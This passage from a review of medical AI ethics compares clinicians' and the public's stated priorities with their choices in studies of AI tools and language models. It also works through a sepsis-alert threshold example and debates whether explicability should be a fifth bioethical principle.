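A patient's choice to use an AI app instead of a doctor is less free if her alternative is no care. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends its app by arguing that AI will matter most for people who would otherwise go without care. The app may be a great improvement for such a patient, but her use of it does not show that she is happy to do without a doctor. Patient autonomy therefore supports a right to a human decision on request, affordable and prompt enough to be a realistic option, but not a human decision in every case.

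#### Someone to answer for the decision

Software cannot apologise to patients or compensate them, so a person or organisation must answer for what it does. But a person need not make each decision. A company could explain how its system works, disclose its error rate and pay for any harm the system causes, much as a drug manufacturer answers for tablets it did not prescribe. The section on accountability discusses who should bear legal responsibility.

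Requiring a sign-off can make accountability worse. If a physician has ten seconds for each renewal, her approval makes her answerable for decisions she had no real chance to judge. LaRocco and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which the AI acts and the clinician bears the liability. The person who decides needs enough time and information to disagree if she is to be held responsible fairly.

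Whoever decides how confident an AI must be before it acts alone also has a good deal of control over prescribing, because a higher threshold sends more cases to clinicians. In the prescribing survey, 59.5 percent wanted a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body to set this threshold, while 5.3 percent would leave it to the AI company.

### The objection that clinicians are defending their status

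Clinicians have an interest in keeping decisions for themselves. If an app can renew a prescription for a few dollars, a clinic loses income and a doctor may lose some authority. The Welsh professionals endorsed their own right to refuse AI, and most of the US prescribers opposed AI doing part of their job. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged Utah's licensing board to preserve physician oversight. On this view, self-interest would explain clinicians' appeals to human control.

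The best reply is that people with no professional status to protect gave similar answers. Members of the Welsh public also preferred more professional input to speed, and their top condition for AI was that the professional could depart from its recommendation. These answers went against one of their own interests, because they would wait longer for less automated care. They could still be mistaken, for example if they overestimate how often doctors catch errors. Both groups were volunteers who answered before the Microsoft results appeared.

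The prescribers' answers are less helpful in showing whether they were concerned about safety or status. They were more willing to give up routine renewals than new prescriptions. That fits a concern for safety, since a new drug carries more unknown risks, but it also fits a concern for status, since renewals are the dullest part of the work. Their comments do show self-interest, though they worried mainly about being blamed for AI's mistakes rather than about losing authority. If that worry explains much of the opposition, support should rise where someone else accepts liability.

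Doctors may be right that an AI has missed a drug interaction even if they want to keep their authority, and a company may be right that its system is safe even if it profits from AI prescriptions. Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations deserves the same scrutiny as physicians' warnings. The useful evidence for judging both is how often physicians and AI correct each other's mistakes and what happens to the patients.

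## Whether stated priorities match choices

A doctor may sincerely rank patient privacy first and still choose an AI tool that sends scans to an outside company. She gives up nothing by ranking privacy first, but using the more private tool might take her an extra hour a day or lead her to miss several tumours. She may also not have considered the specifics of the case when she ranked the values. For example, speed may matter more to her than usual if a patient has a suspected stroke and the nearest specialist is two hours away. Or she may have understood "privacy" as a rule against gossip and not thought about sharing data with companies.

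When a health professional ranks privacy highly but makes a choice that seems to conflict with that ranking, the reason affects how reliable the ranking is. If she thought privacy required giving up too much, the ranking overstates what she would give up for it. If the case was unusual, the ranking may still describe most of her choices. If she understood the word "privacy" differently, her ranking and her choice do not conflict. Telling these explanations apart requires rankings and choices from the same people, and few studies have collected both.

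### Weights on principles and judgements of cases

*The four principles* (Page, 2012) reports both the stated priorities and the choices of 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. The students read four medical dilemmas, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient's right to end his life. They rated how ethical the action in each case was and whether they would do the same. They then compared six principles, the usual four plus confidentiality and truth-telling. For each of the 15 possible pairs, they said which principle mattered more and by how much. The Analytic Hierarchy Process turned each student's comparisons into six weights that add up to 1.

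Non-maleficence had the highest average weight (0.25) and truth-telling the lowest (0.12), with the other four at 0.15 or 0.16. But the weights did not predict the students' judgements. The largest of the 24 correlations was 0.17 in size, which would account for about 3 percent of the variation in judgements. In the transfusion case, where beneficence conflicts with autonomy, the correlations were 0.06 for beneficence and −0.01 for autonomy.

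Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when they decide. The evidence for this is not very strong. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed modest links between stated priorities and choices. The students' comparisons were also fairly inconsistent, which makes the weights noisy and any real link harder to find. Their inconsistency averaged 0.32 on a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random answers, and the usual limit is 0.10.

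The details of a case could also explain the result. Page describes earlier research in which Israeli social workers gave their principles different weight in different cases. A student may generally want parents to decide for their children but make an exception if the child would die. She values autonomy and has a reason for choosing against it, but a correlation would not reveal this. Since the students were not clinicians, the study also can't show how doctors use the principles.

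### Priorities inferred from doctors' decisions

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used doctors' decisions in 50 clinical dilemmas to infer how they weigh principles, rather than asking them. Each case in the test, VALUEPRISM, describes a patient and two medically reasonable recommendations, and the doctor must choose one. In one case, a very premature baby on a ventilator has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, and the doctor can either continue intensive care or switch to comfort care.

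A language model drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because medical evidence settled the matter or because the conflict did not fit the four principles. They edited 24 of the remaining 50.

Each option has a label for each of the four values: +1 if it promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. Subtracting the second option's label from the first option's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2. The model then assumes that

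log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

where p is the probability of choosing the first option, and the w's are the weights of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero when both options are equally likely and negative when the second is more likely.

Take an invented doctor with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, who must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. Suppose that keeping him violates his autonomy and discharging him promotes it, a difference of −2. Keeping him is one step better on beneficence and on non-maleficence, and one step worse on justice. The log-odds of keeping him are

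0.8 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.0,

which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or about 27 percent. If her weight for autonomy were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the log-odds would be zero and she would be equally likely to choose either option. In practice, the calculation runs the other way. The researchers know the choices and the labels, and look for the weights that fit them best.

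Twenty-five US physicians decided all 50 cases between January and June 2026. They often disagreed, and in 24 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.244.

The researchers converted each set of weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. The table shows the shares for the physicians as a group, the two physicians with the highest and lowest shares for autonomy, and three of the twelve language models they also tested.

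| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest share for autonomy | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest share for autonomy | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
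| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The shares exaggerate the differences between the weights. Each value's share is e^(w/0.262), where w is its weight, divided by the sum of that expression over all four values. The invented doctor's weights would become shares of about 64, 20, 9 and 6 percent, although her weight for autonomy is less than twice her weight for beneficence. The pooled shares imply that the physicians' weight for autonomy was only about 0.11 higher than their weight for beneficence. If one option promoted autonomy and violated beneficence, and the other did the reverse, the model would predict that the physicians split about 56 to 44 in favour of autonomy.

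The pooled figures also don't show that most of the physicians fell into two groups of similar size. Autonomy had the largest weight for 12 of the 25 physicians, beneficence for 11, and non-maleficence and justice for one each. However, 50 choices per physician are not many for estimating individual priorities, and only 11 physicians had weights that clearly differed from equal weights.

The language models were much more consistent than the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and most gave the same answer almost every time, even where physicians were divided. Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians' priorities. The other four, including GPT 5.2, gave much less weight to autonomy than the physicians as a group. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later version the researchers tested in July, gave autonomy a 12 percent share and fell just inside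 the range. The models' written answers usually discussed values on both sides before recommending the same option again, so the values a model mentions are a poor guide to its choice.

The value labels are the weakest part of the method. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, they agreed only 59 percent of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value, not about whether the effect was to promote or violate it. With the new labels, the top value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full order for only two. Mostly the same models remained closest to the physicians and furthest from them. Chandak and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the comparisons between models and physicians than in any ranking of the four values.

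The labels also record whether a choice upholds or violates a value, but not by how much. Keeping a patient in hospital for an extra night against his will would count as violating autonomy, and so would amputating his leg. If strong conflicts over autonomy happen to be common in the test cases, autonomy will seem to matter more in general than it does.

In the Welsh ranking, professionals put beneficence and non-maleficence above autonomy. The contrast with these results does not show that doctors say one thing and do another, because VALUEPRISM measures priorities in patient care, not priorities for AI systems. A doctor may respect a patient's refusal of surgery and still care more about an AI tool's accuracy than about whether patients can refuse it. "Autonomy" also meant different things in the two studies, since the Welsh item could include clinicians' own freedom to decide. The studies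 questioned different people too, and the US physicians came mainly from academic medical centres and gave about an hour of their time unpaid. Chandak and colleagues do, however, cite earlier research that found a gap between physicians' stated priorities and their decisions.

### Radiologists choosing between AI tools

The best evidence on how professionals choose between AI tools is an experiment with 114 German radiologists. Von Wedel and Hagist (2022) ran it between September 2020 and March 2021 and reported it in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*. Each radiologist made ten choices between two hypothetical tools and could choose neither. The tools differed in maker, task, quality, price per scan and time saved.

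Time savings accounted for 38 percent of the total importance, the tool's task for 32 percent, quality for 22 percent and the maker for 8 percent. These figures exclude price, but raising it from €3 to €9 per scan reduced a tool's appeal more than any other single change.

The experiment measured only what radiologists wanted from a tool beyond adequate quality, so it doesn't show that they put speed and money before patients. Even the lowest-quality tool in the experiment found the same abnormalities as the radiologist. Von Wedel and Hagist originally included worse tools, but removed them because the radiologists who helped design the experiment avoided every one, whatever else it offered. Those radiologists apparently required adequate quality before they considered speed or price.

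Even then, the order depends on the range of time savings offered. Judging by their choices, the radiologists would pay about €3.01 more per scan for a tool that finds abnormalities they would miss. They would pay about €5.16 more for one that speeds up diagnosis by 50 percent instead of 10 percent, but only €2.94 more for one that speeds it up by 30 percent. If the largest time saving offered had been 30 percent, quality would have ranked slightly above time savings.

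The payment system may also have influenced these choices. German practices earn more by reading more scans, but little or nothing extra for reading them better, and three-quarters of the respondents worked in outpatient care. A radiologist who values quality highly may be unable to afford a tool that improves it without saving time. The experiment did not include privacy or accountability as features, so it can't show what radiologists would give up for either. It found no clear difference between the 46 percent who already used AI and those who did not, although the groups could have been too small to reveal a moderate one.

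### Whether explanations change what doctors do

Health professionals often say they want explanations from AI, as most of the UK doctors in Warrington and Holm's survey did. But experiments have found less evidence that explanations, or information about a system, affect what doctors think and do.

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US family and internal medicine physicians a fictional case about a patient, Jess, and an AI tool, MedAssist. They randomly assigned each physician to decide either whether to prescribe Jess an antidepressant or whether to refer Jess for an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder assessment. They also randomized whether physicians read more or less information about the tool, and whether the tool recommended the prescription or referral.

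More information made no clear difference to physicians' confidence in their decision, their view of whether the tool had improved care, or any other outcome. The type of decision mattered somewhat more. Physicians in the prescribing case trusted the tool less to give consistent recommendations, saw less benefit in it and relied more on their own examination. These differences were about 0.2 points on five-point scales, and the two groups did not clearly differ in confidence. Still, they are consistent with the answers of the US prescribers in the previous section, who were more reluctant to hand over riskier decisions.

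Physicians with earlier exposure to AI were more likely to say that the tool had raised their confidence (by 0.27 points) and improved care (by 0.35 points), but they did not trust the tool more. The exposed group included physicians who had never used AI but considered themselves quite familiar with it, so the result does not separate experience with AI from knowledge of it. Only about 4 percent of the 10,000 physicians invited took part. *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the study's published plan, reports that three months of emails brought in only 35 responses, after which the researchers turned to letters.

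Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) examined how explanations affect doctors' use of AI advice in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* reports that they found AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation of the recommendation did not increase that influence. Doctors' reports of how much the explanations had influenced them were also unrelated to the actual influence. If doctors misjudge this about prescriptions they have just written, their general statements about explanations may not reliably predict how they will use them.

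But an explanation can be useful without making advice more influential. A good one should make doctors more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow bad advice, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. Doctors may also want explanations for other purposes, such as justifying a decision to a patient afterwards. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestions. This shows how much the advice influenced them, but whether patients would benefit depends on how often it was right.

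The setting may also change how much clinicians want an explanation. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) used birth dates to assign 68 German clinicians to one of three invented cases. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated explainability at 4.47 in an intensive care case and 4.54 in a cancer case, but at 3.92 in an emergency where the team had to decide quickly. In all three cases, they tended to agree that they would put explanation before trust in the system and to reject the reverse. The groups had only 21 to 24 people each, all from one course on medical teaching. Besides the time pressure, the emergency case also differed because the clinicians and the AI disagreed.

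Most participants in *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study with intensive care staff in 24 countries, said that proof of an application's benefit and safety was far more important than explainability. Following a well-tested system that gives no explanations would be consistent with their stated priorities.

### Choices by the public

Researchers have run much larger choice experiments with the public than with clinicians. The results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences between the AI systems the experiments offered.

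Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each person chose between two such visits six times. The researchers varied the visits' features at random and calculated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

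| Feature | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Training data represent the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
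| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, they most often mentioned the AI's performance (26 percent) and the presence of a clinician (23 percent). These reasons matched their choices fairly well, probably because respondents were explaining a choice they had just made rather than ranking abstract values.

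In Denmark, performance seemed to matter very little. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,027 adults chose between AI systems for diagnosis and treatment. Whether a physician was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8 percent of the total importance, explanation for 27.3 percent, testing for discrimination for 14.8 percent and performance for 6.6 percent. The Singapore experiment described earlier, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, used an adapted version of the Danish questionnaire, and the same three features ranked highest, in the same order.

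Every system in the Danish experiment was at least as good as a physician, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse ones would probably have given performance more weight. The US results also suggest that the range of performance tested matters. If the US study had left out the AI that was worse than a general practitioner, the largest possible gain from better performance would have been about 13 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the gain from having a clinician present. The table lists these studies alongside the radiologists' experiment and two citizens' juries in the UK.

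| Study | Who chose | Least accurate system on offer | What counted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Wedel and Hagist | 114 radiologists, Germany | As good as a radiologist | Time saved, leaving price aside |
| Ploug and colleagues | 1,027 adults, Denmark | As good as a physician | Physician's responsibility |
| Bracic and colleagues | 3,000 adults, US | Worse than a general practitioner | Performance |
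| van der Veer and colleagues | 36 jurors, UK | Less accurate than a human expert | Accuracy, in the health cases |

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe the UK juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In February 2019, two groups, each of 18 people, spent five days hearing from expert witnesses and discussing the evidence, then voted on three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, one matched the expert's accuracy and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

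Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only nine chose it for screening job applicants, and eight for a criminal justice case.

The range of accuracy can't fully explain why the jurors differed from the Danes. Based on the average values from the Danish experiment, the total worth is −0.589 for a system that performs as well as a physician and partly explains itself, and −0.569 for one that performs significantly better and explains nothing. Danish respondents should therefore have split about evenly between the two, whereas the UK jurors overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one. The jurors had several days to consider what errors would mean for patients, and they judged specific cases instead of AI in hospitals generally. They may also have had a clearer idea of the gain in accuracy than the Danes,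 who read only the words "significantly better".

The juries also recorded both a stated priority and a choice from the same people, which most of these studies did not. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would give one. At least ten jurors therefore considered an explanation important and chose to do without it. The case and the meaning of "explanation" were the same in both questions, but in the vote, choosing an explanation meant giving up accuracy, a trade-off that was not part of the question about importance.

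The jurors' reasons also help explain why they voted differently outside medicine. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant do better next time, but a patient who receives a well-matched kidney has little use for one. One group compared receiving the kidney to winning the lottery: "you just need to know that you won".

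## What the findings mean for the principles and design of medical AI

A hospital manager who reads the Welsh ranking might conclude that the hospital's AI systems should put benefit to the patient first. Her argument would run as follows:

1. Health professionals rank beneficence first among the values at stake in medical AI.
2. Medical AI should put first whatever health professionals rank first.
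3. Therefore, medical AI should put beneficence first.

The survey supports only the first line. The second is a premise that people who cite such surveys rarely state. It is a claim about what ought to happen, so survey answers cannot establish it.

### From a ranking to a duty

One argument for the missing premise is that health professionals have expertise. A nurse on a surgical ward knows how often alarms interrupt her and what can happen to a patient whose infection goes unnoticed overnight, but knowing these consequences is different from knowing how much each one matters. An anaesthetist can tell a violinist how often a nerve block leaves lasting numbness in the hand, but she is no better placed than he is to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

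Another argument starts from doctors' duties to patients. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) derives four obligations from the ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Doctors must understand the patient's condition and the options for treating it, trust the evidence they rely on, understand the benefits and risks, and explain these so that the patient can take part in the decision. Software can keep doctors from meeting these obligations, which is a good reason to give them what they need to meet them. The argument does not extend to everything doctors might rank highly, such as protection from lawsuits.

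Acceptance provides a more practical argument, because a system can help patients only if doctors use it. Suppose one system would prevent ten deaths a year if every doctor used it, but only 30 percent would. Another would prevent six with full use, and 80 percent would use it. If the benefit is proportional to use, the first prevents 3 deaths a year and the second 4.8. The hospital should then choose the second, even if doctors prefer it for poor reasons. But it could also try to persuade or train them to use the first, so the argument doesn't show that their priorities are right.

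The most basic objection is that an opinion does not create a duty, however many people share it. In the early 1960s, most US doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the late 1970s, nearly all preferred to tell them. Few people would now say that patients gained a claim to the truth only when doctors changed their minds. Doctors' opinions can still be evidence of what is right, especially if they have thought carefully and heard the opposing arguments. A two-minute ranking in an online survey is weak evidence.

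Most of these surveys also leave out patients, who bear most of the harm when AI fails. The Welsh survey partly fills this gap, since it found that members of the public ranked the principles in much the same order as professionals. But two groups can rank a principle similarly and still want different things from it, as may be the case with accountability.

Professional interests may also influence the answers, though they are more likely to explain why respondents want to reserve decisions for doctors than why they rank benefit to the patient highly.

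Despite these objections, designers should be able to explain why they give little weight to a value that health professionals consistently rank highly. The surveys can therefore inform a design decision without settling it. A designer might answer that patients disagree, or that the professionals misjudged how often a problem occurs.

Gundersen and Bærøe compare four ways of dividing the work of making medical AI ethical.

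| Model | Who makes medical AI ethically acceptable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Doctors, who treat AI results like any other medical evidence and use their own judgement |
| Ethical design | Designers, who build values such as fairness into the software |
| Collaborative | Doctors, designers and others, working together |
| Public deliberation | The wider public as well, through open debate |

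Gundersen and Bærøe reject the ordinary evidence model because doctors can't correct everything that happens before a system reaches them. If a developer violated patients' privacy to obtain training data, doctors can't undo that by using the system carefully. Gundersen and Bærøe favour collaboration for most medical AI, and public deliberation for AI that would fundamentally change how doctors and patients make decisions. On this view, a survey of health professionals is one contribution to a discussion that also includes other people.

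### A sepsis alert with two settings

Even someone who accepts the missing premise may not be able to use a ranking to decide what to build. A hypothetical system, for example, gives each hospital patient a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
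| Sepsis cases found | 45 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alerts | 190 | 48 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19% | 42% |
| Share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 20% | 5% |

Two doctors who both say they put safety first will choose different thresholds if one wants to prevent missed diagnoses and the other wants to prevent needless treatment. The low threshold misses ten fewer cases, but false alerts can also harm patients. Some patients will receive antibiotics they do not need, which can cause allergic reactions and encourage resistant bacteria. False alerts also take up time that nurses could spend looking after sick patients.

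To decide between the thresholds, the hospital has to compare the two kinds of harm. The low threshold finds 10 more cases and produces 142 more false alerts. If missing one case is as bad as h false alerts, the low threshold is better when

10h > 142,

that is, when h is greater than 14.2. Someone who thinks that a missed case is as bad as 20 false alerts should choose the low threshold, and someone who puts the figure at 10 should choose the high one. Ranking safety first is compatible with either figure.

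The answer also depends on how common sepsis is on the ward. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that each threshold flags the same share of patients with sepsis, and the same share of those without it, as before. The low threshold would then find 9 cases with 198 false alerts, and the high threshold 7 cases with about 50. Each additional case found would bring about 74 more false alerts instead of 14. A hospital could reasonably use the low threshold in intensive care and the high one on a ward where sepsis is rare, without changing its values.

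Staff may also stop responding if most alerts are false. The low threshold finds 45 sepsis cases and the high one finds 35, so the low threshold leads to fewer treated patients if staff act on its alerts less than 78 percent (35/45) as often as on alerts at the high threshold. For example, if they acted on 90 percent of alerts at the high threshold but only 65 percent at the low one, they would treat about 32 patients with sepsis at the high threshold and 29 at the low one. These figures assume that staff ignore correct and false alerts equally often.

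"Safety first" does rule out some choices. For example, a third setting that found 35 cases with 100 false alerts would be worse than the high threshold in one respect and no better in any other. It also rules out choosing a threshold because it is cheaper. To help choose between the remaining settings, researchers would have to ask staff and patients how many false alerts they would accept to find one more case, which is closer to a choice experiment than a ranking.

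### Whether the four principles are enough

A fuller set of principles might determine a threshold even if a single value can't. Whether Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are enough for medical AI depends on whether they are meant to classify every ethical issue or to settle what to do about each one.

Gorelik and colleagues tested whether the four principles could classify the ethical issues that medical AI raises for patients. They searched two databases, screened 10,107 articles and kept the 227 that dealt substantively with these issues. Every ethical consideration in these papers fitted under at least one principle. Each principle appeared in a similar number of papers, with 148 discussing non-maleficence, 136 beneficence, 136 justice and 130 respect for autonomy. The researchers concluded that the four principles apply comprehensively to AI in health care and can serve as a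 foundation for more specific frameworks.

The method made the four principles likely to fit the papers well, because the team began with them as its main categories and looked for more specific issues within each. It found 29 issues, including transparency, which it placed under autonomy. The team could still place an issue that fitted badly under the nearest principle, and it did not separately test how well each issue fitted. A list of two principles, "help people" and "respect people", might also have covered all 227 papers.

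A more persuasive result is that the four principles covered issues that general lists for responsible AI left out. Gorelik and colleagues compared their themes with eight common concerns in such lists, including privacy, security and reliability. Two themes, the clinician-patient relationship and the human side of care (such as empathy and dignity), had no counterpart among the eight. A hospital that relied only on a general AI framework could overlook both.

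The four principles are less useful for settling conflicts. Gorelik and colleagues acknowledge that Beauchamp and Childress never intended them as a complete moral theory, and suggest the rule of double effect for some hard cases. Under this rule, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act itself is not wrong, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is proportionate to the bad.

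Both settings of the sepsis alert easily meet the first three conditions. Warning staff about a possible infection is not wrong, nobody intends the false alerts, and the hospital does not save one patient by needlessly treating another. The remaining condition is proportion, which requires that ten more detected cases justify 142 more false alerts, and the rule does not determine whether they do.

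Some ethical theories put principles in a fixed order. *A Qualitative Evidence Synthesis on the Bioethical Issues* (Palmer-Coll, Brokke and Calvo, 2026), a review of 180 sources on AI in health care, discusses the personalist ethics of Elio Sgreccia, who put the defence of physical life first, followed by freedom and responsibility, then the good of the whole person, and finally social duties. This order would settle some conflicts, such as one between a patient's life and a hospital's budget, but not the sepsis case, where missed infections and needless treatment both threaten physical health.

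#### The principles that a Delphi panel left out

A 2026 study examined whether medical AI needs any new principles. It used the Delphi method, in which researchers send experts a series of questionnaires, usually revised in light of earlier answers, to find out where they agree. According to the study's *Table of Excluded Items*, the final results left out four proposals. These were that accountability and responsibility, explicability (roughly, people's ability to understand how a system reaches its results), transparency, and trustworthiness each have "enough intrinsic value to be considered an independent new bioethical principle".

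The four proposed principles may be missing from the table because the experts failed to agree on them rather than rejected them. The table also leaves out two opposing statements about informed consent, that it should always be required and that it might not always be necessary for AI. Anyone who rejects one of these should accept the other, so the experts probably failed to agree on at least one.

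The wording also set a demanding standard, because something has intrinsic value if it matters for its own sake, not only for what it leads to. An expert could consider accountability essential to safe care but value it only as a means of making people careful and helping injured patients. She would then vote against making it a principle, and a reader might wrongly conclude that she thinks it unimportant.

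The study's recommendations include accountability and explanation. *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round* lists a recommendation that professionals, institutions, developers and others share responsibility, and another that professionals and patients should understand enough about AI to make informed decisions, though they need not understand everything it does. The experts therefore seem to have supported accountability and explanation as practical requirements.

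The researchers revised some of these recommendations after the experts had answered. One originally required that patients always know when AI is being used on their health and have the choice to refuse it. The researchers added "whenever reasonable" and a reference to standard guidelines of care, to reflect clinical practice. A hospital could cite the revised version to justify not telling patients about routine software, which the original would have ruled out. Because the experts responded to the original wording, their agreement applies less clearly to the final version.

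#### The case for a principle of explicability

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues have proposed a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. They argue that people need this knowledge to apply the other four principles. A doctor who knows nothing about how an AI system produced a recommendation can't judge whether it will help or harm a patient, respect his wishes or treat him fairly.

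Critics reply that this makes explicability a means of satisfying the four principles, which already require it. Non-maleficence requires a doctor to get an explanation if she needs it to avoid harming a patient, and respect for autonomy requires her to get one if the patient needs it to give informed consent. The critics see no reason to insist on an explanation when nobody needs it for such a purpose.

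A defender of the new principle could answer with a case in which the other principles seem satisfied. A system allocates donated kidneys, and years of tests show it to be accurate and fair. A patient who agreed to its use learns that he is fortieth on the list, and nobody can tell him why. If he has a legitimate complaint, it is hard to describe it as one about harm or bias. A critic could say that justice includes a right to reasons, or that respecting a person's autonomy means explaining decisions that affect him. Both replies are plausible, but they widen the old principles to include what the new one was supposed to add.

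The disagreement is therefore partly about how broadly to read the four principles. Reading them broadly enough to cover explicability makes "respect autonomy" a heading for several duties, which gives designers little guidance. A narrower reading gives clearer guidance but leaves gaps. Even if a philosopher could derive explicability from the other principles, listing it separately makes it harder to overlook. The same reasoning would support listing privacy separately, but a list that keeps growing this way eventually becomes too long to be useful.

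Palmer-Coll and colleagues see too little evidence to rank explicability with the four principles. They consider it mostly an extension of autonomy, and they object that it would apply only to AI, whereas a bioethical principle should apply throughout medicine. But they also point out that doctors have long had to explain their actions to patients. If so, the duty to explain already applies throughout medicine, which supports their claim that explicability is not new but undermines their objection. They would treat explicability as a value for clinical practice and leave open whether further research could justify making it a fifth principle.

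Gundersen and Bærøe give the defenders some support by arguing that a system whose reasoning is hidden can interfere with all four of a doctor's obligations in shared decision-making, so the problem extends beyond consent. Their argument is less convincing where test results can replace an explanation.

Surveys can show that doctors want explanations, and experiments can show what people would give up to get them. Neither can establish whether a patient who goes without an explanation has been wronged, so surveys can't settle whether explicability is a principle.

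### What guidelines emphasise and what professionals rank highest

The dispute over explicability gets a lot of attention partly because published guidelines mention transparency so often. Fernholz and colleagues analysed 43 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and also reviewed academic and legal sources. The table compares their results with three other sources and the Welsh ranking.

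| Source | What it measures | Most prominent, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Fernholz and colleagues | How often guidelines and academic papers on AI mention a principle | Transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy |
| *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* | Share of 673 papers on hospital AI that discuss a WHO principle in depth | Equity (49%), transparency (45%), autonomy (42%), accountability (29%), well-being and safety (26%) |
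| Gorelik and colleagues | Number of 227 papers that discuss an issue | Privacy (107), transparency (93), bias (80), accuracy and efficiency (75), equity (54) |
| Palmer-Coll and colleagues | Number of 180 sources that mention a problem | Lack of evidence for safe use (42), discrimination (40), privacy (36), unclear responsibility (31) |
| Pruski and colleagues | Order in which Welsh health professionals rank ten principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, responsibility, dignity |

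Transparency is first or second in three of the four counts, but the Welsh professionals ranked it seventh. The sources that Palmer-Coll and colleagues reviewed come closest to the professionals' order, since a lack of evidence for safe use concerns both benefit and harm. That review may differ from the other counts because it counted problems instead of principles. An author who wouldn't list "beneficence" as a new issue for AI may still complain that nobody has shown a system to be safe.

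Many guidelines also cover all kinds of AI. A doctor has a duty to help her patients, whereas a company that uses AI to screen job applicants owes them a fair and understandable process but not a job. Beneficence could therefore reasonably matter more in a hospital than in a general guideline, and a hospital that adopted such a guideline unchanged could give beneficence too little weight.

The attention each principle gets in the research literature may affect what developers work on. Of the 44 studies in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* that developed a particular clinical application, 21 discussed transparency in depth, 16 equity, 12 autonomy, 5 well-being and safety, and 3 accountability. The figure for safety is low partly because of how work is labelled, since a team that measures how many tumours its software misses is working on safety even if it doesn't discuss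 the ethics. But the reviewers also found that these studies rarely put the principles they discussed into practice. The publication of the WHO principles in 2021 doesn't seem to have broadened the discussion, since papers covered an average of two principles in depth both before and after it.

### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for turning values into features of a technology. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues introduced it in the 1990s. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) describes three kinds of investigation, each building on the one before. A team designing the sepsis alert could use them as follows.

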